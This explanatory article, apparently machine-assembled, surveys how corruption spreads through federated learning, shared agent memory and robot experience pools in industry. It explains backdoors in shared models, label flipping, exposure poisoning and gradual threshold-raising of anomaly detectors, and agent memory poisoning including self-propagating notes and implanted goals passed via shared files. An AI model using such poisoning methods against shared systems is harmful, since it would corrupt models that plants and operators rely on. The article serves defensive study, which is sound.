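# Contamination and poisoning of federated and shared-memory machine learning in industry

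## How industrial sites share models, experience and memory

Factories and utilities use machine learning to predict tool wear, find defective parts and detect network intruders. These models improve with more training examples, but one site seldom has enough, so sites pool what they learn. Some exchange model parameters, while others put recorded experience in a shared store or let software agents read and write shared notes. In each case, what one site shares changes how machines behave at another, so mistakes can spread between sites as easily as useful lessons.

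Federated learning is the best documented of these arrangements. The participants, called clients, train one shared model while each keeps its data in place, and a central server or process, called the aggregator, combines the results. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) at Google introduced the name and the standard algorithm in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They wanted to train language and image models on the contents of mobile phones without collecting those contents. In industry, a client is usually a plant, a machine or a device.

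### One round of training

A model of this kind is a long list of numbers, its parameters, and training means adjusting them. A round begins when the aggregator sends the current parameters to the clients. Each client adjusts them on its own data, often in several passes, and returns the result. It may return the whole new list or just the change from the old one; that change is the update. The aggregator then averages what has come in, and the next round starts from the average. McMahan and colleagues named their averaging rule Federated Averaging, or FedAvg:

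w′ = (n₁/n)·w₁ + (n₂/n)·w₂ + … + (nₖ/n)·wₖ

Here w′ is the new shared model, w₁ to wₖ are the parameters that the k clients return, n₁ to nₖ are the numbers of training examples they hold, and n is the sum of those numbers. Three plants with 5,000, 3,000 and 2,000 examples have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in the average. If they return 0.40, 0.50 and 0.90 for one parameter, the shared model gets 0.53. The formula does not test whether a value is plausible. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) nevertheless reports that plain averaging was the only rule that deployed systems used at the time.

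McMahan and colleagues averaged the parameters of two neural networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. When the two networks had started from different random parameters, the averaged network performed badly. When they had started from the same parameters, it made smaller errors on the full dataset than either network alone. This is why every round begins by sending all clients the same model. Letting clients train for longer between averages cut the number of communication rounds by a factor of 10 to 100, compared with combining gradients after every step. The paper lists clients that send corrupted updates among the practical problems it does not address.

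### A few plants or thousands of devices

A single client's influence depends on how many clients there are. In *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) distinguish two settings. In the cross-silo setting, between 2 and 100 organisations or data centres take part. The aggregator can identify each one, and most join every round. In the cross-device setting, the population may reach ten billion phones or sensors. A typical application draws 50 to 5,000 of them per round, at least 5% of those drop out, and a given device will probably take part only once.

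A dozen refineries training a common model belong to the first setting, and a utility's smart meters are closer to the second. If ten plants have equal amounts of data, each contributes a tenth of every average, whereas a device drawn with 999 others contributes a thousandth of a single average. Avent and colleagues therefore judge that an attacker who controls one client may be insignificant among devices but could have an enormous effect among organisations.

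Federations usually have a single aggregator. *Balancing the trilemma* (Pinto, Donoso and Gutierrez, 2026), a survey of federated anomaly detection for industrial and other physical systems, describes two alternatives. In a peer-to-peer federation, clients exchange updates directly, which removes the central point of failure but leaves no central authority to vet who joins. In a hierarchical federation, an edge server or regional data centre averages its own group's updates and passes the result upwards.

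Plants also differ from one another. Two lines that make the same part may have machines of different ages and sensors from different makers, so their data differ. Such legitimate differences are called heterogeneity, and they reduce model accuracy. The *Survey of Federated Learning for Cyber Threat Intelligence in Industrial IoT* (2025) puts the loss for FedAvg at 15% when clients' data follow different distributions, though this figure is rough because it is synthesised from several benchmark studies. Heterogeneity also makes contamination harder to recognise, because an honest plant with unusual equipment also sends unusual updates.

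### Why sites share, and what runs today

A pump that fails once in five years gives its owner almost no failure data to train a model on. Most sites also have few or no recorded cyberattacks to learn from. A large shared database would help, but Pinto and colleagues report that industrial owners are reluctant to hand over sensitive samples. Federated learning lets sites share model updates instead of samples, but the updates can still leak information about the data behind them, especially when few clients take part or the updates are very detailed. Pinto and colleagues warn that in a power-metering network, an attacker could work out a particular facility's pattern of consumption.

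For a plant deciding whether to join a federation, the right comparison is between the federated model and one trained only on the plant's own data, and the gains can be large. The *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Framework for Distributed Chemical Process Optimization* (2026) makes this comparison for models that predict product yield at three plants. The federated model's prediction error was about 63%, 78% and 50% lower than that of the plants' own models. In *Federated Learning for Distributed CNC Tool Wear Prediction*, Khan, Stallmann and colleagues (2026) divided real measurements from computer-controlled cutting machines among simulated clients. Their federated models performed nearly as well as a model trained on all the data together and clearly better than models trained locally.

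Predictive maintenance of this sort, quality control and production optimisation are among the high-value manufacturing uses that Kallisch and Gómez identified in *Requirements for Using Federated Learning in Manufacturing Supply Chains*, which reviews 21 papers. For quality control, *FedTR* (2026) proposes a shared camera-inspection model for plants with too few images of their own. It combines federated learning with transfer learning, in which training starts from a model that has already learned a related task. Intrusion detection has a large literature of its own. One design that Pinto and colleagues describe learns the normal behaviour of a power grid to distinguish natural faults from false measurements that an attacker has injected to resemble such faults. Other systems look for malware or botnets, which are groups of hijacked devices under common control.

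Most of this work is research. Pinto and colleagues found that many studies of federated anomaly detection rely on outdated or synthetic datasets, and that tests on physical testbeds or in long deployments are rare. The real-world pilot they single out is at a bank. The closest thing to a working industrial system is a project by Siemens and the software company Katulu, described in the trade publication hitech.at, that applies federated learning to automated optical inspection. The project aims to reduce false alarms and prepare a rollout to other Siemens plants, including some in China. A trade-press account is weaker evidence than a measured trial, but it shows a manufacturer building federated learning into its own production software.

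Adoption between separate companies appears even slower. For *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025) interviewed 21 people with experience of such projects between May and September 2025. Eleven worked on systems in production and ten on proofs of concept, in healthcare, finance, basic research or on general-purpose platforms. Manufacturing is not among the listed applications. The obstacles were mostly organisational. Potential clients had not heard of federated learning, or could not agree on who should pay and whom to trust. Large-scale experience with the method therefore comes mainly from consumer phones, such as Google's keyboard and Apple's speech recognition, and only partly applies to a handful of factories.

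### Three kinds of shared memory

Units can also share experience without averaging parameters, by writing records to a shared memory and later reading or learning from it. Kinds of shared memory differ a good deal in how they handle a record after it is written.

Language-model agents, programs in which a language model plans steps and calls on other software, keep stores of text. An agent at one site might note that a compressor alarm cleared after a filter change. When an agent elsewhere meets a similar alarm, the software searches the store and places the best-matching notes in the model's input. Many of these stores are vector stores, which represent the meaning of each note as a list of numbers and return the notes whose numbers are closest to those of the query. A note takes effect when a search returns it, without any training or change to the model's parameters.

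In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and reward. A replay buffer stores past steps, each with the situation, the action and the reward that followed, and training samples from it repeatedly. If several machines fill one buffer, each learns from the others' trials. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes the usual practice in distributed systems, in which machines stream short fragments of experience into the buffer and new fragments overwrite old ones. Whatever the model has already learned from a bad fragment remains in its parameters after the fragment is overwritten.

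The same paper, from October 2026, provides the clearest example of a third kind, the pooled experience of a robot fleet. Up to 96 two-armed robots did tabletop tasks such as folding a T-shirt or packing a phone into its box. All robots on a task shared a policy, the model that turns camera images and joint positions into movements. The starting policy came from human demonstrations and corrections. The robots then worked by themselves, while operators reset the scene and marked each attempt as a success or a failure.

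Recordings marked as successful enter a shared buffer, and the policy learns to imitate them. Recordings marked as failed serve only as search queries. The software takes a clip of up to three seconds from shortly before the end of a failed attempt, looks for similar moments in successful recordings from any robot, and trains more often on those moments. The improved policy then goes back to the whole fleet. In a test with 16 robots, switching off this search lowered the success rate at phone packing from 86.7% to 64.2%.

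With 96 robots, the success rate for phone packing rose from 79.2% to 98.3%, measured in 120 trials on two robots that had contributed no training data. The other four tasks used fleets of at most 16 or 32 robots, and final success rates on all five tasks were between 93.3% and 99.2%. When only eight robots pooled their data, two of the tasks ended with lower success rates than their starting policy. Each robot collected data for the same length of time, so larger fleets also produced more data, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of fleet size from that of data volume. The 96-robot run lasted one working day in a research setting.

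The test on outside robots shows that a robot can depend entirely on experience it had no part in recording, so a bad recording would affect machines whose own logs contain no trace of it. A single yes-or-no mark from an operator controls what enters the buffer.

### Where these systems sit in an industrial network

Engineers often describe an industrial network with the Purdue model, which divides it into levels from sensors at the bottom to business systems at the top. The lower levels, 0 to 3, are the operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor or control the physical process. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from agencies in seven countries, lists typical uses of AI at each level.

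| Level | What it contains | Typical uses of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, actuators and other field devices | Source of data for training |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small pre-trained models, for example for anomaly detection |
| 2 | Supervision of one line or process | Early signs of equipment trouble |
| 3 | Site-wide systems, including the historian, a database of past process data | Predictive maintenance, advice to operators |
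| 4–5 | Business networks | Language models and agents for workflow, joint analysis of OT and office data |

Shared learning spans these levels. The Siemens project collects data at field level, trains models at plant level and uses a private cloud for deployment, with a public cloud as the fourth layer. A model that runs beside a machine can therefore get its parameters from a computer outside the plant. In the robot fleet, pooled data affects movement even more directly, because cloud servers use the policy trained on the pooled recordings to compute each robot's actions while it works.

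Text stores for agents would mostly sit at levels 4 and 5, where CISA places language models. A false note there can affect the levels below only through a maintenance order, a person who follows the advice, or an agent with permission to act on those levels.

### Accidents, attacks and attackers

Contamination means corrupted knowledge in a shared model or memory, whatever its cause. Much of it involves no attacker. Avent and colleagues list faulty preprocessing software, wrong labels and unreliable clients as causes, and a sensor that drifts out of calibration would also cause it.

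When the program that controls a robot crashes and restarts, an action computed for the old camera image can arrive late and be recorded beside a new one. No error message appears, so a model would be trained on the mismatched pair. To prevent this, the robot researchers' system labels every message with the identity of the process that caused it and discards replies meant for the process that ran before the restart.

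Poisoning is deliberate contamination through training data, updates or memory entries. The aggregator may be unable to distinguish it from accidental contamination. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that an attack on general accuracy and an arbitrary malfunction look alike to a detector. The difference shows over time, because an attacker can study the defence and adjust.

An untargeted attack lowers a model's overall accuracy, though the drop can be small. Shejwalkar and colleagues give the example of a handwriting model that should reach 85% accuracy but reaches only 78 to 82%. Without an independent benchmark, its owner would assume this was the best accuracy available. A targeted attack causes errors on chosen inputs and leaves general accuracy intact, so a routine accuracy test may not detect it.

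A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only on chosen inputs. The trigger may be artificial, such as a small mark the attacker adds to an image, or a natural property of the input. In an example from Avent and colleagues, a model labels every green car a bird. In a factory, a backdoored inspection model might work well except that it passes parts with one particular flaw. The usual measure for such attacks is the attack success rate, the share of targeted inputs or tasks on which the attacker gets the intended result.

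What an attacker can achieve depends on what they control. An attacker who can only alter a site's data, by changing labels or tampering with a sensor, has to rely on the client's own software to turn the false data into an update. An attacker inside that software can write the update directly. Avent and colleagues observe that the first attack is a special case of the second, so direct manipulation is at least as strong. An attacker inside the client software can also see the model, because the aggregator sends the parameters to every client. In a small federation, an attacker who controls a plant can take part in every round and adapt between rounds, and several compromised clients can coordinate. An attacker who controlled the aggregator would need none of this. To poison a text store, an attacker doesn't need to know any parameters and only needs a way to get an entry written.

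Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that research has exaggerated the danger of poisoning. They consider two of eight conceivable combinations of access, knowledge and timing realistic. In the first, an attacker who cannot see the model poisons data once. In the second, an attacker who can see the whole model manipulates updates continuously. In large device populations, they expect the attacker to control at most 0.1% of clients in the first case and 0.01% in the second, whereas earlier studies of untargeted attacks had assumed 20 to 50%. These limits cannot apply to a federation of ten plants, where compromising a single plant gives the attacker 10% of clients. For small federations, they argue instead that manipulated updates are unlikely to be a major risk because contracts bind the clients and professionals maintain the software.

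This argument is about how often attacks will happen, and it was made with banks and hospitals in mind. It is weaker for factories, because a contract restrains a business partner but not an intruder who has broken into the partner's network. Pinto and colleagues also describe many industrial environments as dependent on legacy systems, with outdated protocols that are hard to secure.

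## How one corrupted contribution reaches other units

A bad contribution from one site can reach the others through the averaged model or through a shared memory. An aggregator mixes every update with the rest before any site receives the result, whereas a search of a shared memory can return a single false entry word for word.

### Dilution in the average

When ten plants with equal amounts of data train a shared model, one plant can cancel the other nine's updates to a parameter. For example, if nine plants send +0.10 in one round and the tenth sends −0.90, the average is zero and the parameter doesn't change.

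To cancel the updates from the nine honest plants, the tenth plant needed to send one nine times as large as any of theirs. If it can send nothing larger than the others do, its worst choice is −0.10, and the average becomes (0.90 − 0.10)/10 = 0.08. The model then makes four fifths of the progress it would have made with ten honest plants. The bad update has little effect because the honest ones outnumber it, which is called dilution. Dilution works only while something limits the size of an update, because an attacker who writes updates directly can scale them up.

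FedAvg weights each plant's contribution by the size of its dataset, which the aggregator usually cannot check. A malicious client could therefore gain influence by exaggerating the size of its dataset. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of backdoor attacks, prevents this by giving all clients equal weight.

Corrupted data usually produces updates of ordinary size, and in experiments averaging dilutes them strongly. In *Federated Art Chase* (2026), malicious clients relabelled pictures of circles as donuts during 50 rounds of FedAvg. The false labels had an effect only when they covered most of the circle pictures in the whole federation. With 64% of the circle pictures relabelled, the final attack success rate was 12.6%. With all of them relabelled, it reached 80% by round 7. The paper's explanation is that averaging came close to training on all the clients' data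 together, which follows the majority label. That approximation is better for this experiment, in which most of the network's parameters stayed fixed, than for training in general.

The effect of corrupted data depended on its share of the relevant examples, which can differ greatly from the share of clients that supplied it. If one of ten plants has recorded nearly all known cases of a rare pump fault, it supplies nearly all the labels for that fault. If those labels are wrong, the other nine plants have almost no data to counter them.

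Some shared models combine votes instead of parameters, and a corrupted minority may have almost no effect on them. In *BRFID* (2026), three clients each contributed 100 decision trees to a network intrusion detector, and one client trained its trees on flipped labels. The detector's accuracy changed by at most 0.02 percentage points, because the 200 clean trees outvoted the 100 corrupted ones. But this was an easy test, because each client was about 99.9% accurate without an attack and the clean trees therefore seldom disagreed. On harder inputs that split the clean trees' votes, the corrupted third could decide the outcome.

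### Build-up and wash-out

A federation trains over many rounds, and a bad client can shift the shared model in the same direction in each one. These shifts accumulate unless the honest plants' updates counteract them.

In a simplified model, each plant moves a parameter halfway from its current value to the value its own data favour in each round. Nine plants favour 0, and the tenth, which has corrupted data, favours 1. Starting from 0, the shared average rises to 0.05, then 0.075, and levels off at 0.10, because the nine plants make larger corrections as it moves further from 0. Once the tenth plant returns to honest data, the value halves every round, falling towards 0.

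If a parameter matters only for inputs the nine plants never see, training on their data does not change it, so they return it as they received it. The shared value again rises to 0.05 in the first round, but this time it keeps rising, passing 0.5 in round 14 and reaching 0.92 after 50 rounds. It does not fall back when the tenth plant stops.

A backdoor resembles this second case because honest clients have few or no examples that contain its trigger. But real networks use the same parameters for many inputs, so training on ordinary data also disturbs the backdoor somewhat, and it fades over time. The speed of fading varies widely between backdoors.

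Dao and colleagues measured how quickly backdoors faded on two image datasets. An attacker controlled 10% of the clients for 300 rounds, then honest training continued for another 300. On small colour photographs, about one of the ten clients in an average round was malicious, much as in the ten-plant example. A simple backdoor reached an attack success rate of 58% and stayed above 50% for 263 rounds after the attack ended. On handwritten characters, the same kind of backdoor started stronger, at 65%, but stayed above 50% for only 48 rounds. A backdoor's strength during the attack was therefore a poor guide to how long it would last.

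Many aggregators multiply the average update by a factor, the server learning rate, before applying it. Dao and colleagues found that a higher rate made the backdoor build up faster but also disappear faster, because recent updates, poisoned or clean, replaced older ones sooner. They recommend a middle setting of 0.4 to 0.6.

*STAIN-FL* (Kaur, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) studied a federation closer in size to an industrial one. Its four clients all took part in every round of training a model to detect unusual events in surveillance video. The compromised client, which held 38% of the training data, labelled unusual events filmed in low light as normal. When it attacked continuously, the shared model missed up to 77% of these events, but overall accuracy fell by 7.5%, enough for an operator to notice. When it attacked occasionally, the model missed up to 57% of them, and overall accuracy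 fell by only 1.7%.

After the continuous attacks, the backdoor's success rate took an average of 82 rounds to fall below 25% and stay there, compared with 120 rounds after the occasional ones. Kaur and colleagues conclude that occasional poisoning embeds the backdoor more firmly, but the evidence for this is thin. Nearly all of the difference comes from one of the five attack settings, and without it the averages are 88 and 89 rounds. With FedProx, a variant of FedAvg that keeps client models closer to the shared model, the order reverses. Some of the remaining misses may also be ordinary errors, since dark scenes are difficult even for a detector that hasn't been poisoned. Even 82 rounds would take more than a year and a half in an industrial federation that averages once a week.

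The effect at other sites can be severe while it lasts. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (Mitra, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) simulated four airline operators that jointly train a model to predict engine failures, using NASA's synthetic engine data. One compromised operator planted a backdoor that hides an approaching failure when certain sensor values appear. The backdoor had a 94.9% attack success rate in the shared model, with no statistically significant change in accuracy on clean data.

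They also tested a federation that shared only the layers that turn sensor readings into general features, while each operator trained its own final layers on its own clean data. This did not protect the honest operators, because the corruption was in the shared layers. A plant that adapts the common model to its own equipment can therefore still inherit corruption from another plant.

### The memory cycle

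A false entry in a shared memory spreads when a search retrieves it, someone acts on it, and an agent records the result as a new entry, which later searches can retrieve in turn. Suppose an agent at one plant writes that a certain compressor alarm is harmless, when it actually signals a leaking valve. Weeks later, the same alarm sounds at a second plant. The agent there finds the note and advises the crew to carry on, and the shift ends without trouble because the leak is slow. The agent then records that the crew ignored the alarm and nothing happened, which looks like independent confirmation of the first entry.

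*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar loop in simulations of chat agents. The agents repeated stored claims about a user, and the user's replies then reinforced the stored profile. The survey also lists messages between agents and data passed to other software as routes for contamination. Disabling the memory may not be enough. In one experiment it covers, some agents passed on implanted goals through shared files instead. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) examines contamination between personal assistants that have private memories and no direct contact. The contamination spreads through material that their users share.

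Other entries do not dilute a retrieved note, because a search selects entries instead of averaging them. In the ten-plant example, a bad update had a tenth of the weight, whereas the false compressor note appears in full in the model's input, even if the store also holds 10,000 correct notes about other machines. Correct notes about the same alarm can help if the search returns them too and the model relies on them more. As with averaging, the danger is greatest for rare situations about which few others have recorded anything.

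Deleting the original note would leave the second plant's entry in place. Agent software also often condenses long records into summaries, which can preserve an influence while removing the signs of it. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested this with hostile language in *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*. They ran 200 pairs of simulated discussions that differed only in whether one agent was hostile or constructive, and gave later agents a running summary and the message they were answering. An automatic filter, which scores text from 0 to 1 and flags anything above 0.5, passed every summary. Yet later agents averaged 0.141 on the same scale after hostile discussions and 0.001 after constructive ones.

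Cleaning up before summarisation worked much better than cleaning up afterwards. When Wang and colleagues removed hostile passages before the software summarised them, the gap fell from 0.140 to less than 0.001. When they rewrote suspicious summaries afterwards, a gap of 0.086 remained. The test involved hostility rather than a false fact about a valve, and the later agents also saw the preceding message. With that message hidden, a gap of 0.097 remained, so the summaries alone carried much of the influence.

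Corruption can also spread through the generated data used to train robots. Some robots learn from a world model, a program that predicts how a scene will change and can generate artificial practice runs. In their survey *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that one poisoned world model could generate many poisoned runs and contaminate robots whose developers never handled the original bad data. They infer this from known attacks on generative models and do not measure it in a fleet of robots.

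### How fast entries multiply

A toy calculation shows when a false entry spreads and when it dies out. Suppose eight units read each entry and a quarter of them save a derived note that repeats the error. Each entry then yields two new ones, so the first leads to 2, then 4, 8, 16 and 32, for a total of 63 after five generations. If only a tenth of readers save a note, each entry yields 0.8 new ones on average, and the expected total never exceeds five.

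The branching ratio is the number of new entries per old entry, and the threshold is one. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) proves a corresponding result for failures that spread through a fleet of agents. Cascades stay bounded below the threshold but can spread to a large part of the fleet above it. The toy figures assume that every derived note gets eight new readers, but in a real fleet the readers would soon overlap and growth would level off.

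*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurements of such spread. It studied notes that instruct agents to pass them on. The agents met in pairs, exchanged messages and then forgot everything about the meeting except what they had saved in files. The first carrier passed its note to the next agent in 61% of meetings. Later carriers passed it on in 55% of meetings if they had saved it in their identity file, which the software loads at every start, and in 17% if they had saved it in an ordinary file. Agents that had saved it in an ordinary file usually didn't mention it.

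A note keeps spreading when each carrier infects more than one other agent on average, meaning the branching ratio is above 1. If a carrier infects a share p of the agents it meets, it must therefore meet more than 1/p agents. At 55%, two meetings are enough, while at 17% it takes six. An automated search had selected these notes for their ability to spread, so an ordinary false maintenance note would presumably spread less.

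The rates also depended on the model, the agent's instructions and the setting. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted completely, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Adding a brief warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's instructions stopped nearly all transmission. Papadopoulos and colleagues also built a copy of a social network for agents, where a note had to compete with unrelated posts, and the same search found no notes that spread well there. When they examined activity on the real network, they found several attempts, none very successful.

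Researchers at the network company Cisco found a way to corrupt the memory of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, through a routine software installation that the user had approved. They called it MemoryTrap, according to *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, an article from the software security foundation OWASP. The corrupted memory affected every project and session on the user's machine and survived restarts. The version they examined placed the first 200 lines of its memory files among the model's standing instructions, which the software loads every time. Anthropic removed those lines from the instructions in version 2.1.50.

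Cisco demonstrated persistence for one user and named the spread of bad practices to teammates as a risk, but did not measure that spread. In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, the Cisco researcher Idan Habler warns that a poisoned entry could move to other users and to subordinate agents, but he gives no rates either. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, cites an earlier study in which poison spread more readily among agents with a shared memory than among agents with separate ones.

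### Why a fleet fails together

Contamination in a shared model affects every site that runs it. An input that triggers a backdoor at one plant will trigger it at the others. Accidental errors spread the same way. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) predicts that, because few companies can afford to develop language models, many agents will run on a small number of similar ones and share their flaws.

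Such failures defeat the usual remedy of keeping spare units. A study of robots that would maintain data centres in orbit, *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026), gives a simple formula:

A ≈ (1 − q) · A₀

A₀ is the share of time that enough robots would be working if they failed independently, and q is the probability of a failure that disables all of them. With A₀ = 0.9995 and q = 0.001, availability falls to about 0.9985, so the fleet is out of service for three times as long. Adding robots raises A₀ but doesn't change q.

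Comparing identical units does not reveal a fault they share. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that one unusual case can mislead all agents built on the same base model at once, and that their agreement then looks like reliability. If three plants run the same inspection model and all three pass a part, the second and third results add little evidence that the part is good.

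Using different models helps only to a limited extent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports an experiment in which five coding agents, running on 23 models, wrote 48 versions of the same program. Diversity reduced shared failures, but the versions were far from independent. A federated plant that runs a different model from the others also loses some of the benefit of joining the federation.

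### Faulty sensors and wrong labels

None of these routes requires an attacker. Suppose the shared model is a single alarm threshold, and a temperature sensor at one of the ten plants reads five degrees too high. That plant trains honestly and sends a threshold that is five degrees too high. Averaging makes the common threshold half a degree too high, so the nine healthy plants receive their warnings slightly late. The tenth plant gets its alarms 4.5 degrees too early, because its readings are still five degrees too high. Further honest training cannot remove the error while the sensor stays in service, because the same false data enter every round.

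In *ASMR*, Konstantin, Fuchs and Mukhopadhyay (2025) simulated ten clients that classify images of human tissue, three of which trained on images spoiled by grease spots and similar defects. The researchers deliberately chose defects that lowered the shared model's performance by 50 to 60%, so the result shows that bad images alone can ruin a shared model, but not how often they do. *Beyond Parameter Space* (2026) adds a software fault in which local training fails and the client sends random parameters, which are unrelated to the shared starting point that averaging depends on.

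When an operator wrongly marks a failed attempt as a success in a shared pool of robot recordings, the whole fleet is trained to imitate it. The harm depends on how often the recording is sampled during training and how many good recordings show the same point in the task.

Text memories can pass on a bias in the same way. In *Memory Contagion*, Liu (2026) used an automatic evaluator that preferred long answers to choose which of an agent's answers to store. A later agent that retrieved them also wrote longer answers, although nobody had rewarded it for length. Summarising the stored answers reduced the effect by 84%. This is compatible with the results on hostile discussions, because a summary shortens a text but can easily keep its stance.

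Liu found that a preference for length spread even when only a fifth of the stored answers were biased. However, only the oldest of three models picked it up, and a second bias, towards answers that cite authorities, did not spread in any of 15 controlled runs. *Always-On Agents* cites the work as showing that no level of contamination is safe, but these results do not support so general a claim.

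## Corrupted training data at a single site

A bad update often begins with bad training data. Most measurements of this problem in industry concern anomaly detectors, which learn what normal operation looks like and raise an alarm when new readings differ too much from it.

### Three ways to shift a detector's idea of normal

Suppose the water level in a tank normally stays between 500 and 800 mm. A simple detector stores this range and raises an alarm when a reading is more than 50 mm outside it, that is, below 450 mm or above 850 mm.

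In exposure poisoning, data from an attack enter the training archive as normal operation. If an attacker once drove the tank to 1,000 mm and nobody marked that hour in the log, the detector learns 500 to 1,000 mm as the normal range. It then raises no alarm up to 1,050 mm, so the attacker can repeat the attack unnoticed. This can also happen by accident. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues, 2026) lists missing labels, misaligned time windows and careless merging of exported files as possible causes.

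False values in sensor records may come from a manipulated sensor or from a later change in the historian. An attacker who controls the level sensor can use regular retraining to raise the detector's limit gradually. A reading of 850 mm raises no alarm, and the next retraining sets the limit to 900 mm. Readings of 900 mm and then 950 mm also raise no alarm, and after two more retrainings the limit is 1,000 mm, far above the original. Random errors in stored values do less harm because they don't push the limit steadily in one direction.

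In label flipping, an attacker changes the labels on the examples a model learns from, for instance by marking a cracked part as sound. A targeted attack relabels examples of one class as another class the attacker has chosen, while an untargeted attack changes labels arbitrarily.

A detector trained on labelled data might set its alarm limit at 900 mm, halfway between the highest normal level, 800 mm, and the lowest level recorded during an attack, 1,000 mm. If an attacker relabels the 1,000 mm record as normal and the next attack record is at 1,200 mm, the limit rises to 1,100 mm. Relabelling normal records as attacks lowers the limit and causes false alarms. Many industrial detectors are trained only on normal data, so they have no individual labels to change. But they treat everything in the archive as normal, so exposure poisoning has the same effect on them as relabelling attacks.

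### Eleven detectors on one water plant

Much of the evidence comes from SWaT (Secure Water Treatment), a scaled-down plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design that purifies water in six stages. At each stage, a programmable logic controller, a small industrial computer, reads the sensors and operates pumps and valves. The plant's public dataset, described in *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020), contains 51 sensor and actuator values for every second of seven days of normal operation and four days with 36 attacks. Each attack is meant to have a physical effect. In some, a false low reading from a level sensor keeps the inflow running until the tank overflows.

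In August 2026, Ozbek and colleagues used SWaT data to compare how eleven anomaly detectors cope with contaminated training data. Each detector trained only on records marked as normal, which the researchers contaminated in three ways:

- Random injection added randomly chosen attack records, which is exposure poisoning.
- Similarity-targeted injection added the attack records closest to the average normal record.
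- Feature noise added small random errors to some of the normal records.

The contaminated records amounted to 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the number of clean ones. For a plant that trains on a month of data, 1% is about seven hours.

The researchers then set each detector's alarm threshold on clean, labelled data and tested the detector on other clean data. Their main measure was the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attack records the detector catches, and is 1 for a perfect detector. The table gives averages over three runs, and its last column shows the largest loss among the twelve combinations of method and amount.

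| Detector | What it measures | F1 without contamination | Attack records missed without contamination | Largest loss of F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | How quickly random splits separate a record from the rest | 0.733 | 42% | 0.000 |
| Histogram (HBOS) | How rare each sensor's value is | 0.771 | 34% | 0.007 |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | Departure from the main patterns in which sensors vary together | 0.813 | 31% | 0.045 |
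| One-class support vector machine (SVM) | Position relative to a boundary around the normal data | 0.814 | 29% | 0.068 |
| Robust covariance (MCD) | Distance from the centre of the data, after trimming | 0.726 | 32% | 0.126 |
| Clustering (CBLOF) | Distance to clusters of records, and their size | 0.754 | 39% | 0.182 |
| Autoencoder | Error in reconstructing one record | 0.867 | 20% | 0.302 |
| Sequence autoencoder (LSTM-AE) | Error in reconstructing 30 successive records | 0.881 | 20% | 0.442 |
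| Nearest neighbours (KNN) | Distance to the fifth-closest training record | 0.848 | 23% | 0.648 |
| Local outlier factor (LOF) | Density of records nearby, compared with that around its neighbours | 0.876 | 14% | 0.660 |
| Angle-based detector (ABOD) | Variation in the angles to nearby records | 0.874 | 20% | 0.674 |

The first four detectors held up well. The last three lost about three quarters of their scores and ended between 0.20 and 0.22. A detector that flagged every record as an attack would score about the same, since 12% of the records are attacks. Much of this damage occurred with only 1% random injection, which lowered the scores of KNN, LOF and ABOD to between 0.31 and 0.40 and halved that of the sequence autoencoder to 0.44. The ordinary autoencoder declined more gradually and scored lowest at 10%.

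The three weakest detectors all compare a new reading with the few training records nearest to it. KNN, for example, uses the distance to the fifth-closest record, so five stored records of an overflow can make the next overflow look normal, even if the archive holds many thousands of correct records. A histogram detector is more stable because it counts how often a value occurs in the whole archive, and a value found in 1% of the records is still rare. Text stores for agents have the same weakness as KNN.

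Among the detectors that held up, robustness came with more missed attacks. Without contamination, isolation forest missed three times as many attack records as LOF. Ozbek and colleagues consider PCA and the SVM the best compromise. Both also train quickly. PCA took 1.5 seconds, compared with 264 for KNN.

The autoencoders matter most for federated learning because they are neural networks, whose parameters an aggregator can average. KNN and LOF store the training records, which plants don't want to share. Both autoencoders ranked in the middle, with settings the researchers chose partly for good performance under similarity-targeted injection. Autoencoders tuned only on clean data might do worse.

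Feature noise hardly affected any detector, but the errors were random and typically only 15% of the sensor's standard deviation. The result is therefore little evidence of how the detectors would handle a sensor that drifts steadily in one direction, or the gradual manipulation in the tank example.

In small amounts, similarity-targeted injection was often less harmful than random injection, although KNN, LOF and ABOD failed under it at 10%. The selection rule took no account of how each detector works, so this result doesn't show that careful selection is no help to an attacker. Ozbek and colleagues also cite 2009 work by Rubinstein and colleagues showing that poisoning can distort PCA-based detectors in particular. PCA's good result in the benchmark therefore applies more to careless contamination than to poisoning by a skilled attacker.

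One feature of the test design increases the measured losses, and another reduces them. For ten of the eleven detectors, the researchers split the data at random, record by record, so injected records and test records could come from the same attack, seconds apart. This represents an attacker who repeats an attack, but it doesn't show whether training on records from one attack would hide a different one. The researchers also reset each detector's alarm threshold using clean, correctly labelled data. A plant with a contaminated archive may have no such data, so its detector could do worse than the benchmark suggests.

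### Detectors that retrain on new data

Machines wear and processes change, so plants often retrain their detectors on recent data. Kravchik and Shabtai studied this practice in 2020 using an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. It reconstructs familiar data almost exactly, so a large error triggers an alarm.

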